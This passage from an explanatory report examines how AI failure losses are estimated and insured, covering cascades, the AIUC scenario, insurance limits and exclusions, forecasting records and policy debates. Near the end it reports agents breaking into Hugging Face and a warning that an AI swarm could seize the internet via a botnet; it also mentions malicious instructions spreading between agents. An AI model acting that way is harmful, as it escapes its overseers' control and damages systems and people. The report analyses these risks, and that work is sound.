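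An AI failure could do less or more harm than these. A developer can restore an old model on its own servers within a day, without anyone having to visit 8.5 million machines. But both software failures stopped computers, so the victims knew at once, whereas losses from wrong AI outputs can grow for months before anyone starts to count them.

### Cascades

Direct damage often triggers further losses. A firm that can't ship its goods leaves its customers without parts, and the customers then lay off staff, who spend less. If each dollar of loss causes r dollars of further loss, and each of those causes r more, the total is

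*total loss = direct loss ÷ (1 − r)*, as long as r is below 1

The total is twice the direct loss when r is 0.5, ten times when r is 0.9, and twenty times when r is 0.95. A small error in r therefore changes the estimate much more when cascades are strong than when they are weak.

*Pirates Without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared the customers of firms hit by the NotPetya cyberattack with similar companies, and found that supply chains had amplified the initial fall in profits about fourfold. An estimate based only on the firms with infected computers would have missed most of the lost profits.

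The attacks of 11 September 2001 are another example. Trout and colleagues estimate the total loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for loss of property. The total was therefore about 2.7 times the direct damage. They report that most of the remaining loss came from fear, which changed how people spent their money.

Losses can spread when insurers withdraw cover. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Bank loans required that cover, so airlines stopped flying and large construction projects halted until the government intervened. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives a similar example from shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers without liability insurance, so when tankers carrying Iranian oil lost theirs, Iran's exports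 plummeted even though the ships were undamaged.

Separate AI harms can also make each other worse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), argues that many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, could cause a catastrophe by gradually weakening a society until it can't survive a shock that it once could have. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. In a hypothetical case, a power failure costs $10 billion, and a chatbot fault that spreads false emergency advice costs $1 billion. If both happen in the same week, people may follow the false advice during the blackout, and the total could be $20 billion instead of $11 billion.

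Adding up separate scenarios leaves out the extra $9 billion. But ten scenarios form 45 pairs, and modelling every pair would take more evidence than anyone has. It seems reasonable to examine only the pairs in which one failure disables the response to the other.

### The $100 billion scenario

The most widely quoted figure for a severe AI failure comes from the study by Trout and colleagues, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published in July 2026. In their worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage removes several trillion dollars from American output over five years, as firms stop adopting AI, insurers withdraw cover, regulators react harshly and investors sell.

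Trout and colleagues assume the $100 billion figure as a starting point rather than calculating it from a number of firms, a loss per firm and a probability. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, rightly calls it a risk scenario, not a forecast. Trout and colleagues ask risk modellers to produce AI scenarios with quantified losses, including the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

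The step from billions to trillions relies on an analogy with cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues refer to two exercises from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. *Sybil Logic Bomb* (2014) describes a scenario in which malicious code in a popular database program quietly corrupts companies' data, and estimates the cost to the world economy at $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion over five years. *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the insurance market Lloyd's of London, describes an attack on the American power grid that costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Both events are hypothetical, so the AI figure is a scenario with a multiplier taken from other scenarios.

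Turning $100 billion into $3 trillion requires a multiplier of 30, which is high compared with real events. The multiplier of 2.7 from the 2001 attacks would give $270 billion, and a fourfold amplification like NotPetya's would give $400 billion. These events don't rule out a multiplier of 30, since the American economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. Still, $3 trillion is about 2% of US output over five years, and a single failure would have to frighten people for a long time to cause a loss that large.

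Much of the lost output would be growth that never happened because firms stopped adopting AI. Whether to count it as harm from the failure is debatable. If the disaster showed that a product was dangerous, some firms that gave it up would avoid later losses, which an estimator should subtract.

AIUC has a commercial interest in the result because it sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Three of the study's authors, including Trout, work there. Some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until somebody has quantified and managed the risk. The study also has co-authors from universities, insurers and AI developers, but they didn't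 all endorse every claim.

Verisk, which models catastrophes for insurers, expects natural disasters to cost insurers $171 billion in an average year. Insurance covers about 38% of the economic losses from those disasters. If it covered the same share of a $100 billion AI failure, insurers would owe $38 billion. But Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of losses from cyber incidents, and at that rate insurers would owe between $1 billion and $10 billion. Whether the scenario would overwhelm insurers depends on how much they have promised to pay, which many insurers don't know.

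### How insurers look for accumulation

Insurers use the word *accumulation* for many policies that suffer losses from one common event. RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause it across different types of insurance. Trout and colleagues list six sources:

- **Legal change.** One court ruling can make thousands of AI users liable for something that was not their responsibility before.
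- **Cloud companies.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run.
- **Popular applications and tools.** A bug in one of them reaches all of its customers.
- **Foundation models.** A flaw in one can spread to the products built on it.
- **Weaknesses common to the technology.** For example, malicious instructions might copy themselves from one agent to another.
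- **Interactions between agents.** Large numbers of them may behave in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

The first of these involves no technical failure, so an estimator who looks only for faults in the model would miss it. Shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

To estimate accumulation, an insurer specifies one event in detail and calculates what it would pay on every affected policy. The US Treasury runs such an exercise for terrorism every year. AI Frontiers describes the 2026 version, in which terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and specifies that the provider restores its service within 168 hours. Because every insurer works from the same event, the Treasury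 can add up their loss estimates.

The same method would work for an AI failure. In a hypothetical case, a popular model sends payments to the wrong accounts for three days, and an insurer finds that 3,000 of its customers use the model. It assumes that 20% of them, or 600, let the model send payments and that each loses $3 million. If every customer bears the first $1 million, the insurer pays $2 million for each, or $1.2 billion in all. The 20% is the least certain figure because insurers can rarely see what their customers use a model for.

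A scenario gives the size of a loss, but the insurer still has to judge how often such an event might happen. There is some evidence that specialists can do this. In the early years of nuclear power, insurers thought that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000 years. According to Trout and colleagues, later experience showed that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. However, those insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, and few AI insurers can inspect a foundation model in the same way.

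### Policy limits

Insurers can also sell policies without knowing how large a loss might become, because they limit what they will pay. Most limits for AI cover are in the tens of millions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, but that insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions.

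A limit on payouts lets an insurer set a roughly sensible price even if it is badly wrong about the tail. For example, a policy might pay up to $50 million for each failure, with losses following a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million. With an exponent of 2, the insurer pays about $2 million per failure on average, close to the average loss. With an exponent of 1.1, the average loss is $11 million, and the insurer pays an average of $4.2 million. With an exponent of 1, the average loss is infinite, but the insurer still pays an average of only $4.9 million.

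Losses above an insurance policy's limit fall on the policyholder or the victims, so insured losses are a poor guide to total losses when the loss distribution has a heavy tail.

Policy limits also don't stop losses from accumulating across customers. If 10,000 customers have policies with a $50 million limit and one fault hits them all, insurers could owe $500 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, a co-author of the AIUC study, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. According to *The coverage gap*, they can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

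### Silent cover and exclusions

Most policies in force neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call *silent* cover. If an AI agent deletes a client's records, an insurer may have to pay under a policy for professional mistakes, even though nobody considered AI when setting the premium. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. They take the figure from Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance. The figure can't be converted into dollars because the total exposure is unknown.

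Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses, estimated that NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion. It attributed about 90% of that to silent cover, meaning policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Merck's insurers refused to pay because its property policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack of this kind, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

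Insurers are now trying to avoid a repeat. In January 2026, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from a firm's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The insurer WR Berkley proposed going further by excluding any "actual or alleged use" of AI. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, so the number of filings doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

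Some exclusions will be hard to enforce. An insurer might agree to cover a firm's own mistakes with AI but exclude faults in the foundation model. After a loss, someone has to establish which was responsible. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the foundation model without the firm's own instructions and tools. If the error appears again, the fault is probably in the model. This test works only if the firm kept records of the prompts and the developer has not since replaced the model.

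Insurance exclusions mainly change who pays for losses rather than the global total. If a faulty ordering agent costs a bakery $200,000, the loss is the same size whether the bakery or its insurer pays. But a bakery without insurance may close, and its staff and suppliers then lose money too. Exclusions can therefore make losses more likely to spread to others, although they protect insurers from a failure that might otherwise bankrupt them.

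### The case that AI losses are familiar

Many lawyers and insurers think that ordinary policies can cover most AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that liability insurance already covers accidents, including those of self-driving cars. It adds that insurance against employment claims may cover discrimination by a hiring tool, and that a cyber or property policy may pay when a logistics system fails. Jones Day writes for policyholders, who benefit if existing policies apply, but the argument is sound for losses like these, because an injury is the same whether a robot or a forklift causes it.

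The Actuary's *AI Insurability* reports that many insurers are adapting cyber and professional policies to explicitly cover losses from generative AI. Allianz's *AI Risk* finds that losses have not yet grown as fast as the risk. Bloomberg Law's article predicts that most AI events will be severe but not catastrophic, and notes that insurance would hardly matter after harm to civilisation as a whole.

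How well the argument works depends on the size of the event and on how many firms it hits:

| Event | Example | Can existing insurance absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, up to about $500 million | Wolf River Electric's claim against Google | Yes, unless the policy excludes AI |
| Many firms, up to the low tens of billions | CrowdStrike, NotPetya | Insurers could pay their share, but much of the loss may be uninsured |
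| Over $50 billion | AIUC's scenario | Probably not |

The $50 billion boundary is a rule of thumb from Trout and colleagues. Insurers pay far more than that for natural disasters in an average year, but they have charged premiums for those disasters and set the prices using models developed over decades. The world's cyber insurers collect only about $16 billion in premiums a year, so an insured loss of $50 billion would exceed three years of those premiums.

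The argument is therefore strongest for losses that have already happened and weakest for a single fault that hits thousands of firms. Each firm's claim may look familiar, but nobody has set aside money to pay them all at once.

### Government backstops

Governments usually pay much of the cost of the largest disasters, so some people in the industry want the US government to agree in advance to do so. Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as their model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after a nuclear accident, the owners of all reactors together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

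If the same amounts applied to AI, a $100 billion failure would cost taxpayers $86.5 billion. AI developers would also be less able than reactor owners to share a loss, because a few companies dominate the market and a weakness common to their models might affect them all at once.

A backstop could keep insurers in the market after a disaster, weakening one of the links in a cascade. The usual objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence of it in the American terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy. They suggest that the government should charge for AI cover and make security measures a condition of it.

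Setting that charge would again depend on the exponent. At the rate from the two software failures, 0.2 losses a year above $10 billion, the expected cost of covering everything above $13.5 billion would be about $1.5 billion a year if the exponent is 2 and $19 billion a year if it is 1.1. We can't tell from the record which exponent is closer, so the government could end up charging the industry less than a tenth of the expected cost.

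## Deciding when the estimate cannot be trusted

An estimator may get a range as wide as 70 to 70,000 victims, or an expected loss that changes more than tenfold depending on the value of one exponent. Whether anyone should act on such a result depends on how the estimator produced it and on the decision being made, because some decisions would be the same anywhere in the range.

### Six checks on an estimate

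The first things to check in an estimate are the event and the unit of harm. "A 10% risk from chatbots" could mean a 10% chance of one death or of a million. Murray and colleagues aim for claims that specify both, by giving the probability of more than a stated sum in damage per year. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't specify an event or a unit of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats such scores as an input to a risk estimate, because they don't show how often harm follows or how large it is.

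The third check is whether the estimate has a range. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise. "2,183 victims" sounds better researched than "between 200 and 25,000", even if both come from the same simulation.

The fourth is which input causes most of the uncertainty. In the example with 70 to 70,000 victims, knowing exactly what share of users ask about combining medicines would still leave a hundredfold range, while knowing exactly how many of them come to harm would leave only a tenfold one. The estimator should therefore first find out what happened to the people who asked.

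The fifth is dependence, both between systems and between the steps of a chain. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers learn from each failed attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the attackers improve steadily from 1% to 3% over those attempts, the chance rises to 87%.

There should be some observation that could prove the estimate wrong. Nobody can refute "one disaster in 1,000 years" within a career, but the assumptions behind it may be testable. If one assumption is that clerks catch half of all wrong invoices, a firm can plant 100 wrong ones and count how many get through.

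Three estimates from earlier sections do very differently on these checks:

| Check | MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | AIUC's $100 billion disaster | SaferAI's ransomware chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A whole category of risk over five years | A disaster of a given size | One type of gang and victim, with every step listed |
| Unit | Deaths, dollars or damage without a price | Dollars | Dollars a year |
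| Range | Covers the panel's average, not the experts' disagreement | Only "several trillion" in lost output | Covers every link and the total |
| Main driver | Unknown | The multiplier from direct damage to lost output | Visible, because experts judged each link separately |
| Dependence | Not in the survey | Borrowed from cyberattack scenarios | Partly covered, because each simulation run uses one expert's answers |
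| What would disprove it | Little before 2030 | Nothing, because it has no probability | Ransomware losses far from the prediction |

An estimate can pass every check and still be wrong. The ransomware chain does best on these checks, yet its makers advise against using its exact numbers for decisions. The checks are more useful for showing what an estimate should not be used for than for confirming that it is right. For example, an insurer could use AIUC's scenario to test its reserves, but not to set a premium.

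### How forecasters of AI have done

Most estimates of rare AI failures rely on people's judgement, so the past accuracy of that judgement matters. The largest test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 participants about threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 of 172 questions.

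Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems then achieved:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

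They erred in the opposite direction on green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

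Later surveys show the same tendency. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (According to a reader, the set had 15 problems, so this meant solving five.) In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey ended.

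An earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, suggests that specialists can learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

Some AI forecasts have been too low, but others have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, while the forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

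The misses may also represent fewer independent mistakes than they seem to. If the four results in the table were unrelated and the superforecasters' probabilities were accurate, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But one general advance in AI could produce all of them, in which case the chance might be as high as 2.3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts see the run of underestimates since 2022 as one correlated failure, while others think the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI. The essay lists a more recent miss, a forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems in 2026.

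### Why a good record on AI progress says little about catastrophes

People who predicted AI progress well may not be more trustworthy about AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero.

A good forecast of test scores shows some understanding of how fast models improve, but a catastrophe also depends on whether the developer tests for the fault, whether users notice it and how quickly somebody withdraws the model. Underestimating progress also doesn't necessarily mean underestimating harm, because a more capable model may receive wider permissions but may also make fewer mistakes.

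Forecasters also get little feedback on rare events. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who predicts "no catastrophe" every year will be right every year until one occurs.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, but the second never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster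 ahead. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

That result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a contest asked only about one-in-a-million events. The second forecaster, who gives each event a 1% chance, would expect three of them in 300 questions. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none, so a few hundred unrelated questions could expose the exaggeration. But nobody has that many unrelated AI catastrophes to ask about, and skill at judging dam failures or asteroid strikes may not carry over to AI.

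The record therefore can't settle the disagreement about the worst outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

### The case for rough numbers

People who favour using such probabilities reply that everyone makes predictions anyway, and that vague words hide what those predictions are. Hickman (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, but writes in her own name.

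In one example, one person puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second thinks the attack is 80% likely and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. They now know one thing they disagree about and what would change each of their minds.

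The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of a world in which the risk is one in 1,000 makes today's risk at least one in 100,000, ten times what this person claims. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also values numbers because forecasters can revise them and later be held accountable for them. In mid-December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It gave 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters responding to news, but the invasion settled the question within eleven weeks, and a forecast about AI in 2100 can't be tested that soon.

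Narayanan and Kapoor worry that putting a number on a guess gives it undeserved authority. In their account, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower.

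Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative estimates aren't necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones and are only as valid as their assumptions. They still want quantitative estimates because people can use them to rank scenarios, attach a confidence level and see which step most needs more evidence. Hickman points out that the critics make estimates too. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, she asks by how much.

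### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor say a probability can be justified by past cases, theory or personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits by combining theory with records of thousands of small impacts. Human extinction through AI has no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so only personal judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom on that basis, because it could not justify the restriction to those who reasonably disagree.

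They don't object to forecasts of test scores or economic effects, or to private organisations using forecasts of extinction. Their argument is therefore much weaker against an estimate of outages or dosing errors, which resemble past events, than against an estimate of extinction.

Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes resilience as their overall approach to catastrophic risks, and the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) defines it as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They recommend paying people who report security flaws, helping schools and hospitals test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Better screening would also stop some attackers who had never used AI. By contrast, a ban on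 releasing powerful models has a single point of failure. They estimate that models anyone can download lag only months behind the best, so one advance that made training cheaper could defeat the ban.

Commenting on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. He argued that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they put the burden of evidence on those who want to limit freedom. This addresses who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't show that resilience would be enough if the risk were high. No preparation would let people recover from extinction the way good backups let a hospital recover from a cyberattack.

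Resilience also requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is why resilience has received too little money and cooperation in the United States. A government with $1 billion to divide between hospitals and power grids still needs a rough idea of which is in more danger.

### The case for precaution

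Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that an action suspected of risking ruin should not go ahead unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and that the people proposing it bear the burden of proof. They use "ruin" to mean harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. They wrote about genetically modified crops rather than AI.

A small risk of ruin grows when it is repeated. If each release of a new model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin, any single release might look worth the risk, but the chance of ruin over 1,000 releases would be 63%. Using an expected loss assumes that good outcomes can offset bad ones, which is false when a bad outcome rules out any later gains.

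Critics reply that precaution has large drawbacks of its own. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for restrictions based on harm that nobody has yet seen, though they don't reject precaution in every case. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They argue that to enforce limits on powerful AI, governments would have to control which models people may publish, and that the controls would grow as the technology spread.

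Taleb and colleagues can answer that a society can recover from a delayed invention but not from ruin, and that they reserve the rule for risks of ruin. They would leave ordinary risks, including serious local accidents, to normal risk management. On this reading, the rule does not apply to a fault that misdirects payments for three days, however many countries it reaches.

Governments can't demand near-certainty that every technology is safe, because almost any technology could end the world in some imagined scenario. Someone has to judge which routes to ruin are plausible, so precaution also needs a probability, though a much rougher one. Developers also couldn't easily prove that their models are safe. Touzet and colleagues found that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They recommend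 the same for AI, but say that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees. A precautionary rule would therefore in effect ban any model that could plausibly cause ruin until research produces systems whose safety developers can prove.

### A decision that does not need a precise estimate

Before arguing about an estimate, it helps to check whether the decision depends on it. Suppose again that a faulty update would seriously harm between 70 and 70,000 of 700 million users. If the developer first releases it to a random 1% of them and finds the fault during the trial, the expected number of victims falls to between 0.7 and 700.

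Suppose the delay costs $10 million. The trial then costs about $144,000 for each person it protects from serious harm at the low end of the range, and about $144 at the high end. If protecting one person is worth more than $144,000, the trial is worthwhile across the whole range.

This assumes that the update is faulty and that the trial reveals the fault. If only one update in ten has such a fault, and trials reveal half of them, each figure rises twentyfold, to about $2.9 million and $2,900. Whether to run the trial is then in doubt near the low end of the victim estimate. At the median of about 2,200 victims, the trial still looks worthwhile because it costs roughly $92,000 for each person spared.

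The chance that the trial reveals the fault matters a great deal:

*expected victims = victims of a full release × (1 − 0.99 × chance that the trial reveals the fault)*

| Chance that the trial reveals the fault | Expected victims, low end | Expected victims, high end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 | 700 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 7,630 |
| 50% | 35 | 35,350 |
| 0% | 70 | 70,000 |

A developer who waits for reports of injuries will probably miss the fault. At the low end of the estimate, there is about a 50% chance that nobody in the trial is harmed, and even 700 victims would be hard to notice if they lived in 100 countries. But between 7,000 and 70,000 people in the trial would ask about combining medicines. If one in 100 of the answers were dangerous, pharmacists who read 300 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous one. The developer would do better to pay for that review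 than for a more exact forecast of the number of victims.

### A decision that does

At $1 million per victim, a compensation fund would need $70 million at the low end of the range and $70 billion at the high end. A fund based on the median would hold $2.2 billion. In the earlier simulation, about one case in twenty had more than 25,000 victims, and that fund would pay each of them less than $88,000. A $25 billion fund would pay everyone in full in about 95% of cases, but it would usually leave most of the money unused.

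A government could rely less on its first guess by collecting part of the money after a failure, as the American nuclear scheme does from reactor owners. That works only if the companies can still pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets can't cover a $70 billion bill, so the government still needs to estimate the number of victims to decide how much to collect beforehand.

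## How public discussion has described such failures

Most voters and investors hear about AI failures from newspapers, company statements and campaigners. These sources rarely estimate the harm, and nearly all of them gain something if people believe them. Some compare the failure with a known disaster, put a sum of money on it or list it among the risks of an investment. Others describe it as an ordinary accident that institutions can contain, or say that the real harm is already happening. Each description implies how large the harm would be, how likely it is and what to do about it.

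### Comparisons with known disasters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many academics.

The statement ranks the risk as a priority without giving a probability, so people who disagreed about the odds could all sign it. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war have different implications for estimating and reducing the risk. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so an analyst can at least calculate a rate, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A few governments control nearly all nuclear weapons and can sign treaties about them, while preparing for a pandemic requires hospitals and laboratories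 everywhere. People who think of AI as a nuclear weapon will probably want to control a few developers, while those who compare it to a pandemic will want to prepare thousands of organisations.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, tries to reassure people by saying that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article gives probability estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent researcher, said 10% to 20%, but told CNN that such numbers are wild guesses. LeCun and Musk both run AI companies, and Yampolskiy studies the danger he is estimating.

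Later warnings compared AI failures to smaller disasters. In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Guardian that the rush to sell AI risked a disaster like the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937. One of his examples was a deadly software update for self-driving cars. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, fewer than California's threshold of 50, which also counts serious injuries. The fire is famous because it helped end passenger travel by airship. Wooldridge was mainly worried about a similar collapse of confidence in AI, so his comparison is a poor guide to how many people an AI failure might harm.

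Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for regulation, has said that the head of a leading AI company privately told him governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. That scale is ambiguous because estimates of the death toll vary widely. About 30 people died within months of the 1986 reactor explosion, a United Nations-backed study in 2005 estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die, and other estimates run to tens of thousands. Russell's account is also second-hand, and he did not name the executive, so readers cannot check which figure was meant.

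After the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, asked in *Don't look up* why anyone thought the world was ready for human-level AI if one bug could stop airlines and banks. He wanted companies to invest in reliable software instead of "half-baked chatbots". CrowdStrike's faulty update wasn't an AI failure, but it is a closer comparison than nuclear war and more useful to an estimator, because there is a count of crashed machines and several estimates of the cost.

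### "Hundreds of billions of dollars"

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers directed by one controller) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Guide quotes the essay at length in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

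The sum seems too small for the event. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $330 billion a day, so the damage would be about one day's output. If the entire internet stopped working for a week, the loss would surely be larger. Amodei may have meant a takeover that leaves most computers running, as botnets usually do, but then the phrase "the entire internet" overstates the harm he was predicting.

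A $300 billion loss also wouldn't require the whole internet to fail. Parametrix estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion, or about $640 for each of the 8.5 million machines that crashed. At that rate, losses would reach $300 billion if 470 million machines crashed. The number of machines needed might be lower, because Parametrix counted only the losses of large American companies.

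Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei described a danger with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". At $10 million per death, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, about thirty times a loss of $300 billion. The September warning therefore described much less harm, but it included a date.

Amodei did not give a probability for this claim. According to Axios, he has elsewhere put the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome at 10% to 25%, but that is a different event. His estimate of 6 to 12 months corresponds to March to September 2027. He was describing what a swarm could do, so the absence of such an event in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

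Amodei's remedy is to slow down. Adnkronos' *Anthropic, entro un anno Ai può prendere controllo internet* lists three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry in democratic countries, and global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models do what people intend.

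Amodei's warning, based on a rival's accident, served Anthropic's interests, because the company was about to sell shares and presents itself as the careful AI company. However, he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which went against those interests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in.

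#### The security specialists' replies

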